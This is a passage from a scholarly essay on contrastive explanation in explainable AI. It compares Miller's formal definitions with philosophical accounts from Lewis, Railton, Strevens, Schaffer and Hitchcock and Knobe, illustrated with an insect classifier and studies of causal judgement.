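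Miller's Theorem 4 also seems to favour giving both differences together. It formalises Lipton's suggestion that to explain P rather than Q is to explain P on the assumption that one or the other had to happen. The theorem equates the first half of a contrastive cause with an ordinary actual cause in a restricted model, where exactly one of the fact and the foil is always true. Suppose this means that the model contains only bees and flies. Then the wings can't change without the stinger, because the resulting animal would be neither a bee nor a fly. The smallest possible change covers both features, so they form one cause, not the two separate causes that Miller lists.

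Theorem 1 itself fails in some cases. Return to the spider with seven legs, and ask why the program output "Unknown" rather than "Beetle". Of the five features, only the legs are an actual cause of "Unknown". With eight legs the output would be "Spider", and with seven it is "Unknown" whatever the other features are. The only contrastive cause among the features is therefore seven legs instead of six. But if we change the legs to six, the output is still "Unknown", because beetles also have fewer eyes, compound eyes and two wings. In his proof, Miller argues that any missing change would meet CC3, CC4 and CC5, but he does not check CC1, and here the missing changes fail it. (The theorem does survive if the output can be a cause of itself, but then it is trivial.)

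Miller also defines a looser kind of cause, the sufficient cause, which must meet AC1 and AC2 but not AC3. If CC1 and CC3 use sufficient causes, the cause can include the eyes and wings as well as the legs, which solves the problem with the beetle. However, an actual cause still meets AC1 and AC2 when any true event is added to it, so sufficient causes can also include events unrelated to the outcome.

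### What the explainee does not know yet

Contrastive causes depend on the question but not on the person who asks it. To bring in that person, Miller adapts Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation. They represent what an explainee believes by an epistemic state $K$, the set of contexts that the explainee thinks possible before hearing the explanation. A pair $\langle X=x,\;X=y\rangle$ is a contrastive explanation relative to $K$ under these conditions:

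- CE1: $(M,u)\models\varphi\wedge\neg\psi$ for every $u$ in $K$. In words, the explainee already accepts that the fact happened and the foil did not.
- CE2: In every context in $K$ where $X=x$ is true, the pair is a contrastive cause of the fact and the foil, in the version that uses sufficient causes.
- CE3: $X$ is minimal, so no smaller pair meets CE2.
- CE4: The explainee is unsure beforehand whether the events in the pair hold, so hearing them is informative.

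Halpern and Pearl's definition has the same structure, but with a single event to explain and a single set of causes. CE4 is the formal counterpart of Hilton's rule that speakers should not tell people what they already know.

Suppose an entomologist can see the bee's stinger in the image but cannot make out its wings, and asks why the program said "Bee" rather than "Fly". As Miller applies CE3 and CE4, they remove what the explainee already knows, so the explanation leaves out the stinger and is just that the animal has four wings instead of two. This answer is shorter than one based on the foil alone, and it is right for this entomologist, who already knows about the stinger and needs only the wings to have the whole difference.

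This definition assumes that the explainee knows the causal model and can deduce everything that follows from it. An entomologist who knew the whole table could infer from the label "Bee" that the animal must have four wings, so CE4 would fail and there would be no explanation to give. Miller accepts this in an example about a planning program, where he says the explainee does not need an explanation because they can work out the one missing fact. That is reasonable for someone who reasons perfectly, but people often know all the premises and still miss the conclusion.

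Miller also gives a more general definition for explainees who are unsure how the program works. Here $K$ contains whole situations rather than just contexts, and an explanation can include a formula about the program as well as facts about the case. For example, someone who knows every feature of the seven-legged spider but not how the label check works might ask why the check gave "Pass" rather than "Fail". The useful part of the answer is the rule that an unknown label always passes.

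### Comparing two things that both happened

Miller calls questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" counterfactual questions, because the foil did not happen. He also defines bi-factual questions, which have the form "Why P but Q?" Here both events happened, in different situations, and the event used for comparison is a surrogate instead of a foil. Miller takes the distinction from the philosopher Petri Ylikoski. (In the preprint, Miller calls the two kinds of question "alternative" and "congruent".)

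For example, a user might ask why the program labelled one image "Bee" but another "Fly". The conditions for a bi-factual cause are simpler than CC1 to CC5:

- BC1: $X=x$ is a partial cause of the fact in its own situation, $(M,u)$.
- BC2: $X=y$ is a partial cause of the surrogate in the other situation, $(M,u')$.
- BC3: The two halves share no event.
- BC4: $X$ is maximal.

The second image supplies a real situation, so there is no need to construct a hypothetical one. The answer for the bee and the fly is again the stinger and the wings. To turn such a cause into an explanation, Miller uses two epistemic states, each representing what the explainee knows about one of the situations.

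Another example is a planning program with a goal that either of two actions could achieve, each with its own precondition. On one occasion only the first action's precondition holds, so the program chooses that action, and on another only the second's holds, so it chooses the second. An explanation of why the choices differed should cite the preconditions. It should leave out the goal, even if the explainee doesn't know it, because the goal was the same both times.

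Miller thought that researchers in explainable AI had neglected bi-factual questions, although people do ask them. He cited a study by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians used an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care. Some wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, whether or not the diagnosis had been the same.

Bi-factual questions can also compare two versions of a program, such as a classifier before and after retraining. Then the explanation may cite a change in the model's functions rather than in its input. The outcomes need not differ, since a user might expect an update to change a decision and ask why it did not.

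### Problems inherited from the definition of explanation

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, trace some odd results to the 2005 definition of explanation that Miller adapted and Halpern has since replaced. Halpern has also changed the meaning of "sufficient cause", so McAreavey and Liu call Miller's looser causes "weak actual causes" instead.

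One example is a forest fire that either a lightning strike or a dropped match could have started alone. The explainee does not yet know about the lightning, the match or the fire. Halpern's revised definition gives the natural result that lightning would explain a fire and so would a match. Under the 2005 definition there is no explanation, because the explainee must already be certain of the fire.

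The results are worse in another example, where lightning can start a fire by itself but a match can do so only if someone has also spilled benzine. The explainee knows that lightning struck but not whether anyone dropped a match or spilled benzine, and is sure that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine. The 2005 definition rejects lightning as an explanation, partly because the explainee already knows about it. It accepts "lightning and no match", because without a match, the fire depended on the lightning. Under Miller's definition, one answer to "Why was there a fire rather than no fire?" is then that nobody dropped a match, which McAreavey and Liu reasonably find nonsensical.

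They propose two replacements. One uses Halpern's revised definition, in which an explanation must be enough to bring about the event in every context that the explainee thinks possible. The other uses a definition by Borner, under which an explainer may leave out part of a sufficient cause (in Halpern's newer sense) only if the explainee is certain of that part. Borner separates potential explanations, which the explainee is still unsure of, from actual ones, which the explainee knows to be true. For the fire with benzine, the definitions give these results:

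| Underlying definition | Explanations of the fire | Answers to "Why fire rather than no fire?" |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Lightning together with any one of: a match, no match, benzine, no benzine | A match instead of none; no match instead of one; benzine instead of none; no benzine instead of some |
| Halpern's revision | Lightning; a match; the fire itself | Lightning instead of none; a match instead of none; fire instead of no fire |
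| Borner, potential | A match together with benzine | A match instead of none; benzine instead of none |
| Borner, actual | Lightning; the fire itself | Lightning instead of none; fire instead of no fire |

Halpern's revision allows the match to explain the fire without the benzine because the explainee can deduce that benzine must have been there. Borner objects that such explanations "confront human agents with riddles". They rely on the same unrealistic assumption about deduction that caused trouble for the entomologist. Borner's definition keeps the match and the benzine together, but the contrastive version again splits them into separate answers, much like the bee's stinger and wings. The definition can also be too strict. In an example where Suzy and Billy may each have thrown something at a bottle that broke, it allows no explanation that mentions Billy's throw.

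McAreavey and Liu show that all three contrastive definitions have the same structure. In each, a contrastive explanation pairs part of an ordinary explanation of the fact with part of an ordinary explanation of the foil in some hypothetical situation, keeping as many variables as possible that differ between the two. Miller had already proved that his definition was equivalent to this. McAreavey and Liu add that the explainee must be sure that the fact and the foil are not both true, a condition Miller's proof needs but does not state.

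The method is simple, but it is only as good as the definition of ordinary explanation it uses. This is a little awkward for Miller's view that explanations are essentially contrastive, because his formal account builds contrastive explanations out of explanations that have no foil.

### Later definitions

Researchers have kept proposing formal definitions, and some use "contrastive explanation" to mean something else. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, report a definition by Ignatiev and colleagues that is common in work on logic and classifiers, in which a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that someone could alter to change the output. They introduce it with the question "why did this happen, and not that?" and cite Miller, but any change of output counts, so the definition doesn't specify a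 foil. For the bee, each of the five features is a contrastive explanation in this sense, including the six legs, which don't help someone who expected "Fly".

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, keep the foil and add a requirement that deals with the problem of the wings. Their answers have three parts, $(\theta,\theta',\chi)$. The first, $\theta$, describes the actual case, $\theta'$ describes the case in which the foil would have come about, and $\chi$ describes what the two cases share. They require that

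$$\theta\wedge\chi\models\varphi\wedge\neg\psi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta'\wedge\chi\models\neg\varphi\wedge\psi$$

Together, $\theta$ and the shared part must guarantee the fact without the foil, and $\theta'$ and the shared part must guarantee the foil without the fact. The whole answer must also be as short as possible. Two wings and the features that bees share with flies do not guarantee "Fly", so "two wings" cannot be the whole of $\theta'$ for the bee, and the answer has to include the stinger.

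Geibinger and colleagues also found that the smallest change that would produce the foil can differ from the shortest reason for it. In their example, a program labels a bird a pelican because it has a pouch under its beak. To be labeled a seagull, a bird must have no pouch, be small, and have either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. This bird is large, with a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The smallest change is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. But the shortest reason for labeling a bird a seagull includes the grey wing, because that is one feature instead of two. An answer based on the shortest reason would therefore mention a grey wing, although this bird could be labeled a seagull without one.

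Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, tried to translate Lipton's Difference Condition directly into description logics, which are languages for storing facts and rules that a program can reason with. In their example, a company hires qualified people who are experts in AI, and anyone who publishes on an AI topic counts as an expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and gets the job, while Bob publishes on mathematics and does not. The direct translation lists the reasons Alice was hired and what one would have to add for Bob to be hired too. One possible addition is that mathematics is an AI topic. This would get Bob hired, but the explanation doesn't include the fact that he publishes on mathematics, so a reader cannot see why the addition matters.

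Mahmood and colleagues therefore include the true facts about Bob that the reasoning needs, and keep them separate from the assumed ones. They also remove facts that Alice and Bob share, such as both being qualified. When several explanations are possible, they prefer the one in which the case for Bob is most like the case for Alice. Bob could have become an AI expert by working in the field or by publishing on machine learning. Since Alice became one by publishing, the preferred explanation is that she has published on machine learning and he has not. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) instead states what two people have in common alongside the difference.

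All these definitions require a foil, or at least two specified cases to compare. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When the questioner does not state a foil, its rule is to work out the answer for every valid foil, meaning every action the program could have taken instead, and combine the answers. If we apply the same rule to the bee, the differences from flies, beetles and spiders together cover all five features. The explainee then receives the complete list of causes, which the contrast was meant to shorten.

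## The view that any true information about causes explains

Miller begins his chapter on the philosophy of explanation by quoting Lewis's definition, which gives his argument only limited support. If any information about an event's causal history explains it, then a program that displays the causes of its output explains more fully than most people ever do, and any fault in the display must be one of communication.

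### Lewis on explaining well and badly

Lewis counts many kinds of statement as information about a causal history. An explainer can name one cause, trace a chain of them, describe the history only in general terms, or even say what it does not include. Someone who asks why a CIA man was present when a dignitary dropped dead learns from the answer "coincidence" that there was no plot. Philosophers' usual example of an empty explanation is the doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis finds a little information even in this answer, because it rules out the possibility that opium does nothing and that the merchants who sell it sneak in to give patients a real sedative.

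The whole truth about an event's causal history is at the other extreme. Nobody could tell all of it, so every explanation anyone gives is partial. The philosopher Carl Hempel had held that a proper explanation is a complete argument from laws and circumstances to the event, and he compared anything less to a note about a hidden treasure. Lewis replied that explanatory information is more like treasure that a shipwreck has scattered over the sea floor. Nobody will ever find all of it, but each coin is worth having and is a clue to where others may lie.

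Partial explanations can be better or worse, and Lewis lists seven ways an act of explaining can fall short. The information may be false, there may be too little of it, or the explainer may have had no good reason to believe it. The recipient may already know it, or may have wanted a different part of the causal history. There may be more information than the recipient can handle, or it may be jumbled. The explainer may also fail to correct a mistake the recipient started with. Most of Miller's complaints about displaying a chain of causes are already on this list.

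But Lewis points out that these faults are not specific to explanation, since they could equally spoil an account of Melbourne's rail and tram network. He concludes that there is "no special subject: pragmatics of explanation". A tourist who asks which tram goes to the beach and gets the timetable for the whole city can reasonably be annoyed, but the timetable is still information about trams. On this view, context determines which part of a causal history is worth telling, but not whether that part is explanatory.

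Lewis does not insist that every piece of causal information should be called an "explanation". He thinks people will readily call a poor attempt either a bad explanation or no explanation, and he does not choose between the two. So he does not support the strong reading of Miller's conclusion, that displaying causes never explains, but he could accept the weak reading, that displaying causes often fails to explain.

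### Railton's ideal text and Strevens's difference-makers

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, made a similar view more precise. He imagined an ideal explanatory text for each event. For an event with deterministic causes, the text would cover every link in the causal network that led to it, describe the mechanisms, and derive the relevant laws from deeper theory. It would be infinitely long if time had no beginning. In Railton's view, scientists try to become able to fill in any part of such a text, though they do not try to write a whole one.

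On this account, a statement is explanatory to the extent that it would help someone answer questions about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" reveals one central feature of the text, and a physics textbook reveals much more. There is therefore a continuum between explaining and failing to explain. Railton noticed the awkward consequence that "The ideal text is more than a hundred words long" explains the event very slightly, because it is true and tells us something about the text. He tolerated this and put such statements near the bottom of the continuum.

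The "someone" in this test is an idealised listener who understands all the terms in the text but does not know its contents. Railton agreed that a good speaker adapts an explanation to the audience, and that a speaker who could supply any amount of information need not flaunt it. But under this test, how explanatory a statement is does not depend on the actual listener. Miller's formal definition makes it depend on the listener, since a fact that explains the label "Bee" to one entomologist cannot explain it to another who already knows that fact.

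In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens took a stricter view than Lewis and argued that the only causal facts that explain an event are difference-makers. To find them, one starts with a description of causes that guarantees the event, then removes or generalises every detail not needed to guarantee it. The greenhouse controller opened its vent at 34 degrees, but it would have done the same at 33, so the exact temperature drops out and "above 30 degrees" remains.

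This is a way to choose among causes, which Miller says merely displaying them does not do, but it doesn't depend on a foil or a listener. Strevens thought that philosophers of explanation should study conversation only as an astronomer might study atmospheric distortion, to see the stars more clearly. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) quote this comparison in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, but they suspect that much of what philosophers have said about explanation itself is really about conversation.

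Strevens's method shortens some explanations, but it cannot replace the foil. The program needs all five of the bee's features to output "Bee", so the method removes none of them. An entomologist who expected "Fly" would still have to work out which two features distinguish a bee from a fly.

### Whether complexity stops an explanation from explaining

Many AI researchers believe that neural networks become less explainable as they become more accurate, because greater accuracy usually requires greater complexity. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that this view confuses explaining with understanding. They consider four well-known accounts of explanation, on which explaining something means deducing it from laws, inferring it from statistical laws, citing the causal processes that led to it, or describing the mechanism that produces it.

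They then ask what happens as an explanation becomes more complex. Suppose someone explains why a steel ball rolled across a table by deducing it from the presence of a magnet and a law about magnets and iron. Adding the friction of the surface, the starting distance and more detailed laws makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. They argue the same for the other three accounts and conclude that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable.

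Erasmus and colleagues' main example is a neural network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. When a hospital used it, its results matched those of experts 90% of the time. One could explain an output by deducing it from the numbers that represent the image, the network's structure and all its weights, and the rule that the program outputs the most probable category. They admit that few users would understand this, but they argue that it is still an explanation, because understanding also depends on the person. They say the user needs an interpretation, their word for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

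The argument is sound if the four accounts are right, but it depends mostly on them. None of them includes an explainee, so nothing about the explainee could count against an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues even say that adding irrelevant claims about "hexed salt" to an explanation of why salt dissolved would make it much worse, but that it would still be an explanation. Anyone who thinks that part of explaining is leaving out irrelevant information will see this as a reason to doubt the accounts.

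Prasetya (2022) replied in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* with a fifth account, on which explaining means using a few patterns of argument to derive many phenomena. Complexity does matter on that account, because a derivation that needs millions of particular weights unifies very little.

Some current AI researchers also judge explanations without considering an audience. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the internal workings of neural networks to find causal explanations of what the networks do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assess such explanations by their faithfulness, meaning how well they fit the model.

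### Whether every why-question has a foil

Miller could accept much of this and still reply that a why-question without a foil is incomplete. Lewis disagreed, because he thought a foil is just one way for people to show which part of a causal history they want to hear about. He gave the example of why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. His answer was that Monash University had invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it would have helped cause a visit to any of the other cities too, so it doesn't answer the question. People can narrow a question in other ways, for instance by asking why something happened "in economic terms", or they can leave it open.

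The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber recognised open questions as a separate type. Miller reports their four types of why-question:

| Type | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Nothing | Why is this leaf yellow? |
| P-contrast | Two properties that one thing could have | Why is this leaf yellow rather than green? |
| O-contrast | Two things | Why is this leaf yellow when that one is green? |
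| T-contrast | One thing at two times | Why is this leaf yellow now when it was green in August? |

Miller's counterfactual questions cover the P-contrast, and his bi-factual questions cover the O-contrast and the T-contrast. His definitions leave out plain-fact questions. Van Bouwel and Weber, who write mainly about history and the social sciences, defended these questions by describing why people ask them. Someone may be curious about how an event fits into the causal structure of the world, or want to know when similar events will happen again.

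*Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, by Shan, discusses a simple example from Paul Markwick. A sample of copper burns with a green flame, and somebody asks what makes it green. They want to know the mechanism and have not been wondering why the flame isn't red. One could say they really want to know why it is green rather than not green. Gijsbers (2018) objects in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* that the only reason to read the question this way is to save the theory. But he also thinks true plain-fact questions are very rare, because the person asking would have to want everything that made a difference to the event.

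Chance events provide another argument for plain-fact questions. In one of Railton's examples, a gardener sprays healthy milkweed with a herbicide. Each plant's chance of surviving the next 24 hours falls from 99.99% to 5%, and one plant survives. Railton thinks we can explain the survival by saying that the plant had a 5% chance after the spraying and that, by chance, it lived. But if someone asks why it lived rather than died, there is no answer. Lewis's reason is that a chance event has the same causal history that the other outcome would have had, so there is no difference to cite.

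Lewis took this to hold however likely the outcome was. The philosopher Elliott Sober sets a less severe limit. He holds that a theory cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. This still rules out explaining why the milkweed lived rather than died, but it allows an explanation of why its neighbours died rather than lived.

A defender of Miller can find a foil in some cases of this kind. Railton says that a muon, a short-lived particle, decayed "because it was unstable", and he notes that this distinguishes the decay from one caused by other particles bombarding the muon. That sounds like an answer to "Why did it decay by itself rather than because something hit it?" The milkweed case is harder for the defender because Railton's account of the plant's survival cites no difference between living and dying. Those who find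 that account explanatory therefore have a reason to accept plain-fact questions.

### Reducing "P rather than Q" to "P and not Q"

Some philosophers argued instead that contrastive questions are really plain-fact questions. Dennis Temple proposed in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", so an answer explains why P happened and why Q did not. David-Hillel Ruben had proposed a related view the year before, in which the fact to explain is that P happened and "eclipsed" Q, meaning roughly that it prevented Q. If either view is right, the foil, Q, only adds a second fact to explain, and a contrastive answer requires at least as much information about causes as a plain one.

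Peter Lipton replied that a contrastive question can be easier to answer than a plain one. He imagined going to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. On Temple's view this should be impossible, since a complete answer to the contrastive question would have to explain why he saw *Jumpers*.

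Gijsbers gives a more striking example. A man keeps sticking a knife in his hand, and when someone asks why, he says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. This might explain why he is using the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

Ruben's version also has trouble with cases where both outcomes could have happened together. Suppose Jones contracted paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and Smith did not. Jones's untreated syphilis explains why he, rather than Smith, contracted it. But as Lipton pointed out, Jones's syphilis did nothing to keep Smith from getting paresis.

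Shan raises a different problem for Temple. When P and Q cannot both happen, "P and not Q" adds nothing to P. Only one person could become US president in 2016, so "Trump became president and Clinton did not" is equivalent to "Trump became president". His majority of the electoral votes explains why he became president, but it would not satisfy someone who asked why Trump rather than Clinton did. That person wants to know why he, and not she, won those votes.

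A reduction by Christopher Hitchcock avoids Lipton's objection. Like Miller's Theorem 4, it rests on the idea that one explains P while assuming that either P or Q happened. If we assume that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which. Shan observes that a defender of foils could accept this, because the assumption has the same function as the foil.

Lipton is right that someone can answer a contrastive question without knowing all the causes. This does not refute Lewis, who never thought an explainer had to know them all. Citing Lipton's preference gives true information about how he came to see *Jumpers*, so by Lewis's definition it partly explains even the plain fact that he saw it. But by the same definition, the man with the knife partly explains the stabbing if his fear of fire had anything to do with his choice. Lewis would have to call his answer a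 very poor explanation, though most people would say that it was no explanation.

### When the foil is simply "not P"

The foil in a contrastive question usually removes some of the causes from the answer, but it may not if it is just the negation of the fact. Miller reports Lipton's view that explaining why a barn burned down, rather than not burning down, would require identifying all the causes of the fire, including the oxygen, and explaining why other barns do not usually burn. Lipton adds that people who ask about the fire don't want all this.

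Miller's definition gives a similar result for the arthropod classifier. Only the stinger and the wings are contrastive causes of "Bee" when the foil is "Fly", but all five features qualify when the foil is "not Bee", because changing any one of them would change the output to "not Bee". The contrastive explanation then lists the same features as the complete causal attribution.

Such questions are common, because many programs have only two possible outputs. If a lender's program can only approve or refuse, "refused rather than approved" means "refused rather than not refused". The foil then excludes none of the causes of the refusal. They all meet Miller's conditions, and the explainer has to shorten the list by other criteria, such as abnormality.

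This is a problem for anyone who uses "not P" to find a foil for every question. If we read the question about the copper as "Why green rather than not green?", it has a foil, but by Lipton's reasoning the answer is a complete list of causes. If we instead accept it as a plain-fact question, information about the causes answers it directly. Either way, causal attribution answers some why-questions.

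Strevens rejected the "not P" reading for another reason. As Gijsbers describes his view, to explain P rather than Q one must explain P and also model the most likely way Q could have happened. Explaining P rather than not P would therefore mean working out how P would most likely have failed to happen, and someone who only asks "Why P?" has not asked for that. Shan replies that a defender of foils can look for a more specific alternative than the bare negation. That would work for the barn, where people probably have in mind the same barn on an ordinary day, but the person who asked about the copper flame may have no such alternative in mind.

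### Whether any true answer can explain anything

Bas van Fraassen gave context a larger role than Miller does. In van Fraassen's theory, as Miller summarises it, a why-question has a topic P, a contrast class X of alternatives, and a relation R that determines which facts are relevant. An answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". It presupposes that P is true, the alternatives are false, and A is true and relevant. The context of the question determines both the alternatives and the kind of relevance. Van Fraassen concluded that explanations are just descriptions that give people the information they want.

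Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had placed no limits on the relevance relation. They imagined someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date, with astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth would then explain his death. With a suitable relation, any truth could explain any other. Harding and colleagues add, following Strevens, that the purpose of a theory of explanation is to say what makes a fact relevant.

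Miller largely escapes this objection because he requires the events in an explanation to be causes, and his tests for causes exclude facts that only make an outcome less surprising. Harding and colleagues repeat Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knew nothing else about him might find the outcome less surprising after hearing about the pills. But he would not have become pregnant without them either, so they did not cause it.

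However, Miller's tests only identify causes within a causal model, and someone has to supply the model. If an astrologer supplied one in which the planets determine when people die, the planets would qualify as causes. This matters less when explaining a program's output, because the program determines what its output depends on. If a program predicts dates of death from horoscopes, the positions of the planets really are causes of its predictions, though not of anyone's death. Even with a correct model, a formal definition can allow irrelevant explanations. For example, Miller's definition would explain the forest fire by saying that nobody dropped a match.

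Context therefore has much the same limited role for Miller as for Lewis. The interests of the person asking determine which answer to give, but only from among those that the causes make possible.

### A dispute about a word or about what an explainer owes

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". Suppose a lender sends a refused applicant an accurate list of two hundred causes. Miller would say the lender has not explained the refusal. Lewis would say the lender has explained it badly, but would also allow us to say that the lender has not explained it at all. Erasmus and colleagues would say the lender has explained it and now needs to interpret the explanation. All of them would agree that the applicant needs something more useful.

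Gijsbers thinks the dispute about foils ends in much the same way. He regards contrastive explanations as fragments of a full plain-fact explanation that nobody could ever give. Since every explanation anyone gives is such a fragment, he sees nothing substantial left to argue about. Shan wonders whether the distinction is then useful, but mentions Petri Ylikoski's more modest claim that we can fruitfully analyse every explanation as contrastive. Miller's practical advice depends on little more than Ylikoski's claim.

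The choice of word can still matter. Railton compared "explanation" with "proof", which logicians, jurors and shoppers use for different things. This is harmless as long as nobody substitutes one kind of proof for another. But if a law required lenders to give applicants "an explanation" without defining the term, a lender could cite Erasmus and colleagues and publish the weights of its neural network.

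Miller and Lewis also disagree on a practical point, which better definitions would not resolve. Miller's explainer has to work out which foil the explainee has in mind, while Lewis's has to work out which part of the causal history the explainee wants. That part may be a contrast with some foil, but it may also be the mechanism, the earlier causes or the overall structure of the process. An engineer who asks why a network misread a mammogram may want to follow the error through all 18 layers. A system that guessed a foil and replied with a single difference would tell that engineer too little.

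## The view that judging causes already depends on context

Lewis would say that Miller gives context too large a role in explanation, but other philosophers hold views that imply causation itself depends on context more than Miller allows. For Miller, an explainer first finds the causes of an event, then uses the question and the explainee's knowledge to choose among them. These philosophers doubt that anyone can find the causes without a context, because whether something counts as a cause may depend on what people compare it with or what they consider normal.

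### Equal causes and contrasted causes

The idea that the first step is free of context goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. He observed that an event usually follows from several conditions together, but people single out one as the cause and call the rest mere conditions. Mill thought they had no philosophical right to do this, because "the real cause, is the whole of these antecedents". Lewis likewise declined to discuss what he called the "principles of invidious discrimination" behind such choices. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote both men and call their position egalitarian. For an egalitarian, the oxygen is as much a cause of a forest fire as the lightning, and people's interests determine only which cause they mention.

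Miller's formal definition of a cause is egalitarian too, since it ranks none of the bee's five features above the others.

In 2005, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed that causation relates four things, rather than just a cause and an effect as usually assumed. Weber and De Bal quote his formulation: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* is a set of alternatives to the cause and E* is a set of alternatives to the effect. Earlier proposals had added only one of these sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, van Fraassen's work on explanation inspired the version with alternatives to the effect, and Hitchcock's work on probability led to the version with alternatives to the cause.

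A natural test for a four-term claim is whether something in E* would have happened if something in C* had replaced the cause. The greenhouse controller opens a vent whenever the temperature passes 30 degrees. If the reading is 34, then a reading of 34 rather than 28 caused the vent to open rather than stay shut, but a reading of 34 rather than 33 did not, since the vent would have opened at 33 too. Both answers are objective, but if someone asks only whether the reading of 34 caused the vent to open, the answer depends on which other reading they have in mind.

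Miller's definition avoids this problem by counting something as a cause if at least one alternative to it would have prevented the effect. He then introduces contrasts at the second step, where his foil plays the role of E*. The choice of step affects the result. The bee's four wings instead of two meet Miller's conditions for "Bee" rather than "Fly", but they fail the test for Schaffer's relation, which only the wings and the stinger together pass.

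Schaffer argued that his view resolves five paradoxes about causation, including the paradox of selection, the puzzle of why people single out one factor as "the cause". Suppose a plant dies while its owner is away. It would have lived if the neighbour who promised to water it had done so, or if any passing stranger had. On Schaffer's view, the conversation determines which alternatives to what happened are relevant. If the people talking have in mind only the alternative in which the neighbour kept the promise, they don't count the strangers among the causes.

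In *Causal Contextualisms* (2013), Schaffer contrasts two views of how context matters. The older view, which he attributes to Lewis among others, is that context affects only which true causal statements are worth making. The newer view is that context also affects what causal statements mean, so one person could say that the temperature opened the vent, another could deny it, and both could be right. Schaffer favours the newer view but admits that it is a puzzle how a sentence's meaning could include these contrasts. A philosopher could also accept the four terms but hold that the circumstances of the cause and the effect, not the conversation, determine the alternatives.

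The philosopher Eric Swanson objected to another assumption in the egalitarian view. Lewis assumed that people can easily talk about all the causes of an event, and Mill assumed that they can do so all at once. Swanson argued that whether a speaker can properly cite something as a cause depends partly on what the speaker has already cited. Once someone has said that the drink caused the crash, it sounds odd to add that the swerve caused it too, because both belong to the same chain of events and the drink already stands for that chain. A program that lists every link in a chain as a cause therefore does something people avoid in ordinary talk. But an odd statement can still be true, so an egalitarian could accept Swanson's observation and treat it as a rule of conversation.

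### Norms in judgements about causes

Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish two kinds of causal knowledge, only one of which treats all causes alike. In their example, an assassin poisons a man's drink while a backup stands ready to poison it if the assassin does not. A causal model of the case shows how each event depends on the others, which Hitchcock and Knobe call the causal structure, and gives no event special status. People also judge that the assassin caused the death and the backup did not, which is a judgement about actual causation. The causal structure is already enough to predict what would happen under any change, so Hitchcock and Knobe ask why people also need judgements about actual causation.

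Hitchcock and Knobe argue that judging causes directs people's attention to what they ought to change. A student who got an F on a test would have avoided it if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both statements may be true, but only the second is useful to her. Hitchcock and Knobe think people use norms to find the useful ones. When something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place, and they rarely do the reverse. A norm can be statistical, describing what usually happens, or prescriptive, describing what should happen.

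The best-known experiment on this is by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens and professors may not, but both do. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but no pens are left. Each participant rated one of two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The mean rating was 5.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 for the statement that the assistant caused it, although the problem depended on both of them in the same way.

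The result goes beyond the preference for abnormal causes that Miller describes, because each participant saw only one statement and did not have to choose which cause to mention. Those who saw the statement about the assistant tended to reject it, and an egalitarian has to say that the statement they rejected was true.

### Whether participants were judging responsibility

Participants may have been judging blame rather than causation. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann also found that people rate a person who breaks a rule as far more causal, which Hilton attributes to participants taking "cause" to mean "responsible". Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) report in *Inference From Explanation* that Samland and Waldmann themselves think people treat such questions as asking who is accountable. If so, egalitarians can keep their view of causes.

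The word "cause" is not a neutral way to measure causal judgments, because English speakers' preference for it depends on how an event came about. If a ball bounces off a girl's foot and hits a vase, they prefer to say that she caused the vase to break, but if she throws the ball straight at the vase, they prefer to say that she broke it.

Hitchcock and Knobe looked for cases that involve a broken norm but no blame. They gave questionnaires to 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In one story, a patient can receive a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor sign for it. Hospital policy forbids the drug for this condition, but the doctor signs anyway, and the patient recovers with no ill effects. In another, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch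 it, but one day both do.

| Statement rated (1 to 7) | All participants | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor, who broke the policy, caused the recovery | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| The pharmacist caused the recovery | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The red wire, which was out of place, caused the short circuit | 4.9 | 5.3 |
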